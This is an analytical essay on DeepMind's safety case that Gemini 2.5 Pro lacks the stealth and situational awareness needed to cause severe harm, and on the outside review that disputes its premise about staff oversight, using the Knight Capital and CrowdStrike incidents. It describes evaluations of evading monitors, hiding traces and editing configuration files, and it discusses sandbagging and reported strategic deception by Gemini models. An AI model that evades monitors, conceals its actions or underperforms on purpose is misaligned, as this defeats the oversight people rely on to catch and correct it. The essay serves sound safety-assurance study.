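# Can ordinary oversight be assumed to stop people from causing severe harm?

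## The premise and the safety argument that rests on it

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough to use for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have written safety cases for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have too since about 2024. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model released earlier that spring. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its aims differed from what its developers intended.

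An organisation normally supervises its staff, reviews their work, limits what they can access and monitors what they do. The DeepMind researchers called this "default oversight", and part of the argument is the premise that people working under it cannot cause severe harm. If so, an AI system under comparable oversight would need exceptional skill at concealment to cause such harm. In April 2026 a team of outside reviewers challenged the premise by citing past incidents in which people under ordinary oversight did enormous damage.

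### What a safety case is, and why AI developers write them

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following fixed rules of product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a developer could follow every rule without working out how its own system might fail. Under a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

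Safety engineers break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, for example that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results or incident records. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence shows that the claim is true. This step is easy to skip, and Feakins and colleagues point to an AI safety case in which researchers attached evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks without an argument linking them. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. If a model fails ten hacking tests, one defeater is that it may have failed on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A finished case should include an answer to each defeater, or an account of how much risk it leaves and why that risk is acceptable.

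A safety case also needs an objective and a scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an AI model that defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For the scope, they list who can use the model, through what interface, with what monitoring, and how much the model may improve before the case no longer applies.

AI developers had a particular reason to borrow the method. Several had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set thresholds of dangerous capability and promise extra precautions once a model crosses one. Such a framework may not explain why a model below the threshold is safe, but a safety case must. Safety cases also let developers use whatever methods suit a given system, which helps because methods in the field go out of date within months. The UK's AI Security Institute made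 safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their frameworks.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, and that critics accuse them of giving false assurance. Safety engineers also criticize AI safety cases in particular. Feakins and colleagues write that aerospace engineers argue an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of that argument. AI developers tend to make their argument at the point of release, on the grounds that testing found nothing bad.

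### DeepMind's argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort safety arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions and monitoring around it. A trustworthiness argument is that even if the system could do great harm, it reliably will not. In a deference argument, people rely on the word of AI advisers they have reason to believe.

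DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument. Such an argument is attractive because it doesn't require proof that a model has the aims its developers intended, which nobody knows how to provide. Anthropic had more to show in its comparable *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which rests on three claims about its model Opus 4: it is unreliable on highly complex tasks, it is weak at deception, and it lacks consistent dangerous goals.

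The fullest outside account of DeepMind's reasoning comes from the April 2026 review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Scheming here means pursuing misaligned aims covertly and strategically. In outline the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
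2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. **So** Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to evade oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's own deployment, such as what limits apply. The safety argument is logically valid. If harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe, so the developer only needs to show that it lacks one.

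For the second step, DeepMind relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model, describes two of them. In a stealth test, the model plays a customer-support agent who can close more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score well, the model must understand how the checks work. In an awareness test, a configuration file caps the length of the model's output, but the task requires a longer one. The model succeeds only if it notices the cap and edits the file. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges.

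Barrett and colleagues judged that these results moderately support the narrow claim that the model does badly on such tasks, and weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the model noticing that a configuration file needs changing. The reviewers found only two of the stealth tests informative, one in which the model must hide the traces of its actions and one in which it must phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it.

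### Where the premise about people enters

The stealth score of two out of five shows some ability. It counts as a failure only because DeepMind set the passing threshold at the level of the most skilled humans, and it chose that threshold because of the claim about staff.

Barrett and colleagues trace the premise to a short paragraph in DeepMind's paper. The DeepMind researchers assert that oversight of employees has historically been enough to prevent all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. They infer that an AI system under comparable oversight would have to be as good at concealment as those few exceptions. In the diagram of the argument, the premise appears without qualification, as the claim that humans subject to default oversight "cannot cause severe harm".

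There is a decent case for this. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs software that billions of people use. Among that many employees, some will be careless and a few hostile, and employers adopted code review, access limits and logging partly to guard against them. If these measures failed routinely, large technology companies would not last long. The paragraph also allows for exceptions among the most skilled people, so one brilliant saboteur does not refute it. And a system with a long record of supervising intelligent and sometimes devious people is a better starting point for reasoning about AI than no reference point at all.

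But if the premise is false, and a person of average cunning can do severe harm under ordinary oversight, then a model with the same access and oversight needs no more than average cunning. If people have done such harm without hiding anything, by making a change that their colleagues let through, that route requires almost no stealth. To cause the same harm deliberately, a model would still have to choose a change that passes for honest work. That takes some concealment, but plausibly far less than the best human deceivers can manage. A score of two out of five would then give little reassurance that the model could not cause severe harm.

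Incidents of human error bear more on DeepMind's case as a whole than on the paragraph about sabotage and takeover, where one could reasonably object that an honest mistake is not sabotage. DeepMind's headline claim covers any severe harm by a misaligned model and does not mention scheming. Barrett and colleagues asked DeepMind what it meant before they began, and understood the breadth to be intentional. As they understood it, DeepMind assumed that oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned, and whether or not it was scheming. On that reading, oversight has to catch open mistakes as well as hidden plots, so a record of mistakes that got through is directly relevant.

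The premise also makes it unclear what kind of argument DeepMind is making. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, an inability argument has to hold even on unmonitored servers, so it can't rest on how well managers watch their staff, as a control argument can. Barrett and colleagues noted on first reading that DeepMind's text describes an inability argument, while its discussion of human oversight suggests a control argument. If DeepMind is making a control argument, it should describe the controls.

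Even without the stealth requirement, DeepMind could defend its conclusion using the other half of the first step, arguing that harm requires situational awareness and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it. That half is also weakly supported. DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus that a model needs at least basic awareness to do severe harm. The reviewers found that the works show awareness to be relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but that neither establishes a minimum level. A model may not even have to work out its situation, since the people who deploy it may include the relevant facts in its instructions.

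### How the outside reviewers tested the case

Barrett and colleagues came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six people each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Its standard is that reviewers should end up with no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

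Each team member first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down concerns, so that the team would not settle too early on a shared view. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, built its own model of the system and its surroundings, looked for routes to severe harm, weighed the test results and searched the literature for counterexamples. Finally, it wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The team had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its headline claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

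The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to correct for developers' bias towards their own products. Their findings are therefore a list of gaps in an argument. The reviewers state that the counter-cases do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur. They also praise DeepMind for publishing the case and being unusually open about its structure and some of its weak points.

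DeepMind's diagram labels the evidence for the premise about people "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues looked for both and found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or empirical evidence for the premise. DeepMind's paper does contain informal threat models, but they describe how an AI system might sabotage code, research or decisions, and don't support a claim about what staff have been unable to do. The reviewers concluded that the premise is better understood as "an intuitive analogy" than as a claim with substantial evidence behind it.

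Barrett and colleagues argued that the analogy holds only if three claims are true: ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, developers will in practice oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees, and AI systems are enough like people in the ways that matter for oversight. They found that DeepMind's paper established none of the three.

They cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, the Knight Capital trading losses of 2012 and the Société Générale case as evidence against the claim about history. They had to choose their own threshold for severe harm (over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident) because DeepMind had set none.

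DeepMind itself had listed several reasons to doubt the comparison between AI systems and staff. A model might have a narrow superhuman ability, such as in coding or hacking, that lets it do harm in ways its overseers cannot follow. It might act too fast for them, or have so many more opportunities to do harm than any employee that it needs less stealth on each attempt. Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers face large volumes of machine-written code, and commercial pressure may keep it weak. DeepMind also had doubts about its tests. They might be too hard or too specific, the model might have underperformed on purpose, and the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. The researchers still expected the safety argument to hold for the near future, but they did not quantify the risk these doubts left or explain why it was acceptable.

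All those doubts concern AI systems or the tests. The reviewers themselves added the doubt about whether oversight works on humans. Their full list of defeaters marks the ones that DeepMind had already raised, and this is not one of them. DeepMind worried at length about whether AI systems are like employees, but seems to have assumed that oversight has worked on employees.

The remaining general findings concern omissions that make the premise harder to test. DeepMind did not specify who reviews what under default oversight, who can step in and how quickly, or what power they have to shut a system down. It also wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google.

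### What the case was used for, and later versions

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case had supported a real decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was exploratory research. This affects how harshly the case should be judged, because they applied the standard for a deployment decision.

On balance, the public record suggests that the safety case was research. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already out by early April 2025, when a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it had been evaluated before release. The paper with the safety case followed in May. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it conducts safety case reviews before external launches when a model reaches a relevant critical capability level, its term for a threshold of dangerous capability. By the company's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none. That month's edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*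 also presents the thresholds for misalignment as "for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting risk. However, DeepMind cited the safety case in the model card, the public summary that accompanies a release, and used the stealth and awareness scores as part of its evidence that the model was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind applied this argument in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, restating that a model needs basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm through the main routes the company considered. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges. External testers found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind replied that severe real-world harm from this was very unlikely because the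 model fell short of the required stealth and awareness. That requirement rests partly on an untested claim about employees.

In the same report, DeepMind set a lower bar for its formal misalignment threshold. It defined stealth as the ability to circumvent "basic oversight mechanisms", which is far short of matching the most skilled humans. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that definition. It appeared on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the external review. The framework now requires periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, once a model reaches this level of stealth and awareness. It requires a full safety case only at higher thresholds, which concern a model's ability to do AI research.

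The 2026 framework also lets the company consider what a model tends to do, which the original case left aside. An Alignment Forum post from the same year, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports a misbehaviour rate of around 2–3% across simulated scenarios.

Then in June 2026 DeepMind published a plan for controlling AI agents. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) that the company now treats powerful agents as potential insider threats and assumes, for planning purposes, that one might be misaligned and actively try to evade oversight. A control argument starts from that assumption, so it relies much less on an analogy with staff.

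Google DeepMind still relies on something close to the original premise for its own staff. In its April 2026 framework, the company judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with the risk that insiders will misuse its models' most dangerous capabilities, in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. It concludes that it needs no further measures for now.

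## What "severe harm", "ordinary oversight" and "cannot" mean

Whether people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm depends on how those terms are defined. If a loss of $100 million is severe, the premise is false, because the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its staff deployed faulty code. If only the permanent ruin of humanity is severe, the premise has held so far, though no one would be left to record it if it had failed. The DeepMind researchers did not define "severe harm", "ordinary oversight" or "cannot" closely enough to choose between such readings, so anyone testing the premise has to define them first.

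### How much harm is severe

DeepMind came closest to defining severe harm in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), a longer paper that came out a month before the safety case and shares several of its authors. Shah and colleagues describe severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately give no number. They include catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity but exclude harm that happens regularly, such as the crash of a self-driving car, since human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. They leave everything in between for society to judge.

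A company can reasonably decline to decide alone how many deaths are tolerable, but without a threshold, a tester cannot tell whether an incident counts as severe. The exclusion of regular harm is a bigger problem. If botched software updates began to shut down hospitals and airports every year, the definition, read literally, would no longer cover those outages. The claim that staff cannot cause severe harm would then still count as true, however much damage they did this way. Shah and colleagues probably meant to exclude only harms that are individually small and that society already lives with. If so, a safety case should state the size of harm it covers and not consider whether the harm is regular.

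The same paper contains a milder version of the premise. Shah and colleagues write that standard safety practices, such as testing, have made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely". They add that this is partly because severe harm is a very high bar. That weakens the argument about staff, because the more the good record is due to the high bar, the less it is due to oversight, and the weaker it is as evidence of how oversight would fare against an AI system.

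*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett and colleagues, takes the numbers it needed from a risk scale and a law. The scale comes from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on physical and personnel security. The law is New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California had enacted a similar law, SB 53, in September 2025. Both laws set the same threshold for "catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; *California SB 53 September 2025*, the copy published by the policy archive AGORA in 2025).

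| Who set the threshold | Harm to people | Money | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | No number | No number | Significant harm to humanity; regular harms excluded |
| Barrett and colleagues | Over 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Over $1 billion in losses | One incident |
| NPSA, "severe" level | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds | One incident |
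| New York and California legislators | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | One incident, in which an AI model did one of three listed things |

The American legislators set a much lower threshold for harm to people than the reviewers did. They counted serious injuries together with deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 60 people meets their threshold even if nobody dies.

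In another respect their definition is narrower, because it requires more than a large amount of harm. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. If a model wrote a faulty update by mistake, a tired engineer approved it, and payments stopped across a continent, the harm probably would not qualify, however large the losses. Barrett and colleagues left these conditions out when they summarised the New York law. A premise about staff can use the legislators' numbers, but their full definition would exclude most honest errors.

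All these thresholds are conventions, and they change. An earlier draft of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, required more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, twice the final figure. British officials also differ among themselves. In the National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, they rate a destructive cyberattack on a water company as "moderate", the middle of five levels. That scenario could involve up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. On the NPSA scale, 150 deaths would be severe. Ratings also change as analysts learn more. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials raised the separate risk of water supply failure to the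 top level after finding much larger effects on essential services than they had expected.

A threshold is still useful, as long as one states it and notices when a verdict depends on it. An incident that caused $5 billion of damage is severe by any of the published thresholds, but whether one that caused $900 million counts as severe depends on which threshold is used.

### Whether a company's own losses count

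Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion threshold in Barrett and colleagues' own definition, so by that definition it isn't a counterexample to the premise, although they call it one of two especially clear ones. The losses also fell on Knight itself. Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 through one trader's unauthorised positions, does pass the threshold, but it also bore its own losses.

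Legislators in both states addressed part of this problem by specifying that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. Both laws define property as tangible or intangible, so on a plain reading this excludes a fall in a company's share price but not money the company loses. If a bank lost $2 billion on a trade and its market value then fell by $6 billion, the $2 billion might count but the $6 billion would not. Without such a rule, one could count much of the same loss twice.

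A company's own losses are the right kind of evidence here, because the paragraph in which DeepMind defended the premise was about employees sabotaging or taking over *the company*. A definition limited to significant harm to humanity might exclude them, since a trading loss is largely a transfer to whoever was on the other side of the trade, and the shareholders took on that risk when they bought the shares.

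Companies also have a strong reason to guard their own money. If oversight fails to protect it, one should be less confident in the oversight that protects strangers, but only somewhat, because a limit on a trader's positions and a review of a software update are different controls. It seems best to record who bore a loss separately from its size. A loss that stayed inside the firm can show that oversight failed, but a loss can show severe harm to the public only if it spread beyond the firm, for example to customers, creditors or taxpayers.

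### Oversight on paper, in practice and in the argument

"Ordinary oversight" can mean the oversight that the rules prescribe, that staff carry out, or that the writer of a safety case assumes. Suppose a software company's policy requires a second engineer to approve every change. On a busy Friday, the second engineer gets a 2,000-line change from a colleague she trusts, skims it for four minutes and approves it. Someone writing a safety case may assume that the reviewer reads every line, judges it independently and would spot a dangerous one. Safety researchers describe the gap between rules and practice as the difference between "work as imagined" and "work as done".

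Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which the gap opens because employees give an AI agent too much freedom. The employees reuse live-system passwords in a test environment, loosen the monitoring because it produces too much noise, or turn off the prompts that ask a human to confirm each step. None of them wants to cause harm, and some would say they were being efficient.

If "ordinary oversight" means prescribed rules that everyone follows perfectly, the premise is nearly impossible to refute. Some broken rule turns up after almost any disaster, so a defender can always reply that the firm lacked proper oversight. If it means the oversight companies actually practise, incidents can count against the premise. DeepMind's argument requires this second meaning because it appeals to history, and past employees worked under actual oversight, including its lapses. A safety case is also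 a forecast, and whether a dangerous act is caught next year will depend on what reviewers actually do. The writer of a safety case may assume stricter oversight than companies practise now, but must then give evidence that staff will keep it up.

Whether oversight is "ordinary" also depends on the comparison group. Supervision differs widely between a bank's trading floor, a hospital pharmacy and a software company, and what was normal in 1995 may be negligent now. A fair test compares an organisation with others in the same trade at the same time.

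DeepMind left these details open, as the reviewers complained. Before anyone can test a claim about ordinary oversight, someone has to answer at least these questions:

- Who reviews the work? This covers which acts they look at, whether they do so before or after the act takes effect, and how much time and expertise they have.
- Who can approve it? If the author of a change can also approve it, the review is optional in practice.
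- How quickly can someone intervene? The answer means little until one compares it with how fast the harm grows. A daily check is adequate for a slow leak of money and useless against a program that can spend it all in an hour.
- Whom does a worried reviewer tell, and what happens if that person is asleep or disagrees?
- Who has the power to stop things, by blocking an action, revoking access or taking a system offline? Can they use it without asking someone who would lose money?

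Barrett and colleagues distinguish between the person who sets a task, the person who reviews the result and the person who can intervene. The distinction is useful because workplaces often have many people who review and few who can intervene, so a reviewer may see a problem but have no authority to act on it. Barrett and colleagues also point out that even people with authority may hesitate because the signs are ambiguous, a shutdown is costly or they are unsure whether the incident is real. An organisation can therefore detect an act in time and still fail to prevent the harm.

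Each answer applies only to the setting it was given for. Oversight that works for 20 people with limited access may not work for 2,000 people who can all change a live system at once.

### Impossible, rare per act, or rare per year

DeepMind's texts make claims of different strengths. The "cannot" in the safety case diagram allows no exceptions, but the accompanying text exempts the most skilled people, and Shah and colleagues describe harm only as "extremely unlikely". The claims about the model also vary. The abstract describes it as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, while the diagram uses an unqualified "could not".

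Taken literally, "cannot" means that no employee could cause severe harm, whatever they did. A single genuine counterexample refutes this, and DeepMind had already abandoned this reading by making an exception for the most skilled employees. A defender will want to claim instead that severe harm is improbable. It then matters a great deal whether the probability is for each act or for a whole organisation over a year.

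Suppose that the staff of a company perform a million consequential acts in a year, such as software changes, trades or adjustments to a machine. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past oversight and causing severe harm, independently of the others. The expected number of disasters is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, which is one a year. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

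So each employee could truthfully say that their next act had a one-in-a-million chance of causing severe harm, while the company had a 63% chance of causing it by the end of the year. Google's roughly 185,000 employees would reach a million acts with fewer than six each. If the acts are not independent, for instance because many of them rely on the same faulty tool, the disasters are concentrated in fewer years, but the average is still one a year.

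One can also start from an acceptable yearly risk and work out how much risk each act can carry. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, which accompanies the National Risk Register, gives likelihood as the chance that a scenario happens at least once in a set period. Its lowest band is below 0.2%. To keep its yearly chance of severe harm under that figure, the company above could allow a risk of no more than about one in 500 million per act.

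Barrett and colleagues write that systems capable of severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion, but they don't say per what. In civil aviation, the familiar figure is per flight hour. A rate of one in a billion per hour is nearly 9,000 times as high as one in a billion per year.

A rate per year still doesn't show whether anyone was trying to cause severe harm. An organisation whose staff almost never cause it may have oversight that is hard to beat, or staff who almost never want to beat it. DeepMind's argument depends on the oversight being hard to beat, because a misaligned model might take every opportunity it got. A low rate of disaster among mostly loyal employees is weak evidence that an attempt would fail.

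A testable version of the premise would therefore be something like "under a described system of oversight, the chance that anyone on the staff causes harm above a stated threshold is below a stated figure per year, and the chance that a deliberate attempt succeeds is below another." This is clumsier than the sentence in the diagram, but it shows how much evidence the shorter version would need.

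### Errors, shortcuts and sabotage

People cause harm under oversight in different ways, and the usual terms for them come from *Human Error* (1990) by the British psychologist James Reason. He first asked whether the action went as the person intended.

If the action did not go as intended, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is a failure of attention, as when a clerk means to type 1,000 but types 10,000. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a technician finishes a repair and forgets to switch the alarm back on. If the action went as intended but the plan was wrong, Reason called the error a mistake. For example, an engineer might do every sum correctly but work out a bridge's safe load from an outdated drawing.

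A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or a safe practice. Most violations are not malicious. People skip a check because they are late, the check seems pointless, or everyone else skips it. James Reason treated sabotage separately because a saboteur also intends the damage.

Slips, mistakes, violations and sabotage differ in what stops them. A confirmation prompt may catch a slip, but it won't catch a mistake, because the person believes the action is right. A colleague may miss the mistake too if both learned the job from the same outdated drawing. Someone committing a violation can remove the safeguard itself, and a saboteur can look for a place that has none.

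Deliberate acts are better classified by their purpose than all treated as misuse. Human error covers slips, lapses, mistakes and violations in which someone took a shortcut to do their proper job, with no wish to cause harm, such as a nurse who skips a double-check to reach a patient sooner. Misuse is the deliberate use of authorised access for a forbidden purpose, such as theft. Sabotage is misuse in which harm is the aim. A trader who exceeds his limits in the hope of a profit is misusing his access, but he isn't a saboteur, because he isn't trying to cause harm.

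Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use two of these words differently. They define misuse as a user telling an AI system to do harm, and a mistake as an AI system causing harm without realising it. Their definition of misalignment is broad enough to include a model that knowingly causes harm without trying to hide it.

These definitions give four questions to ask about any incident: whether the person had authorised access, whether ordinary oversight was in force, whether the harm passed the threshold, and whether the act was deliberate. If the first three answers are yes, the incident counts directly against the premise. The fourth answer determines which part of DeepMind's case the incident bears on. Deliberate misuse bears on the paragraph about sabotage, and error bears on the broader headline claim.

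1. Did the person have authorised access? An outsider with a stolen password does not qualify. A contractor or a supplier's employee does, if the organisation let them in to do the work.
2. Was ordinary oversight in force? The standard is what comparable organisations practised at the time. If managers knew that staff routinely skipped a check and let it continue, then oversight without that check was ordinary there, and one has to ask whether it was ordinary elsewhere.
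3. Was the act an error or deliberate? If it was deliberate, one should separate a shortcut, a forbidden purpose and a wish to do damage, and note whether the person concealed anything.
4. Did the harm pass the threshold? The test is the outside reviewers' threshold, with a note of who bore the loss and whether a nearby threshold would reverse the answer.

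## Errors by authorised staff that led to severe harm

Knight Capital lost $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician missed one of eight servers during a software update. Nobody at Knight meant any harm or hid anything. The outside reviewers paired the incident with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, but the two are not equally good counterexamples to the premise that ordinary oversight stops staff from causing severe harm.

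### Knight Capital, 2012

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of its orders passed through a routing program called SMARS, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues.

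SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded, and it stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept trading past the filled order if anything had started it, but nothing did for seven years.

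In July 2012 the programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that Knight's customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors. To turn it on, they reused a yes-or-no setting on orders, called a flag, that had once turned on Power Peg. From 27 July, staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but the technician missed the eighth server. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

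Staff had a chance to catch this before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own.

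Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, it lagged when trading was heavy, and nobody had linked the account to a control that could block orders. Knight also had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

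Knight's customer interface and order management system both screened for erroneous orders, some trading groups had position limits, and compliance staff carried out regular reviews. But most of these checks came before orders reached the router, and no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also did not require a second technician to check the installation. The SEC judged that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

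The technician had authorised access, and the omission was an error, probably a lapse in James Reason's sense. Knight's loss fell short of the $1 billion threshold, though some other traders also got worse prices. The loss was still growing when staff stopped the router. At the average rate of about $10 million a minute, it would have reached $1 billion roughly 98 minutes after the losses began.

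It is harder to say whether Knight's oversight was ordinary, but it looks poor for 2012, though probably not extremely unusual. The SEC found that the firm had broken a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the router's team did not. A defender of the premise could therefore say that proper oversight was missing. However, the SEC had never enforced the rule before (SEC, 2013), so there was little evidence of how well other firms complied. The SEC's order also cites recent cases in which it had penalised three stock exchanges over weaknesses in their systems or procedures.

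### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that large organisations install to detect attacks on their computers. Part of it, called the sensor, runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor and, between releases, sends out small data files that describe new patterns of attack.

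Before the outage, CrowdStrike checked sensor code much more carefully than data. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new sensor version went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files went through an automated validator and then, with no staged release, to customers, including those who had chosen to stay on an older sensor version.

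The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of detection to the sensor. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file defining this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testers did not notice because their test data had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepts anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The new type passed a stress test on 5 March. Over the next seven weeks, CrowdStrike released four sets of detection rules that used it, and they worked as expected.

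On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more detection rules. One required the sensor to compare the 21st input with a specific value. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, which made it read memory past the end of the list and crash Windows. Engineers withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but someone still had to repair each crashed machine by hand.

CrowdStrike said its staff had released the file with confidence because of the stress test in March, their trust in the validator and the success of the earlier releases. These were sensible reasons, but all three failed because of the same hidden mismatch. The test and the earlier releases had used wildcards, which did not expose it, and the validator checked the new file against the wrong number of sensor inputs, 21. Safety engineers call this a common cause, a single fault or false belief that defeats several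 barriers at once.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The true number may be higher, since Microsoft based its estimate on crash reports that customers chose to share, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

The loss estimates differ mainly in what they cover. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the cloud monitoring and insurance company Parametrix, estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Health care firms bear the largest share, $1.9 billion, and six airlines lose a total of about $860 million. *The UK Cost of the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024), by the cyber risk modelling firm Kovrr, estimates a cost to the British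 economy of £1.7 to £2.3 billion (about $2.2 to $3 billion), based on CrowdStrike's market share and an assumed average downtime of 24 hours. The outside reviewers' figure of $2 billion or more in Britain comes from this estimate, via a news article.

Estimates of insured losses are much lower. Insurance Insider's *CrowdStrike industry loss estimated at $300mn-$1bn* reports that the broker Guy Carpenter expected $300 million to $1 billion. This is consistent with the larger totals, because Parametrix thought insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion loss it estimated.

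None of these firms is neutral. Parametrix and Kovrr both sell services that look more valuable when outages look expensive. Still, the American loss alone would fall below $1 billion only if Parametrix's estimate were more than five times the true figure. Gorelick (2024) reported in Fortune that one airline, Delta, put its own cost at $500 million, though Delta was then seeking compensation and had a reason to overstate it. It is safe to conclude that the outage passed the threshold, and that most of the loss fell on people outside the company that made the error.

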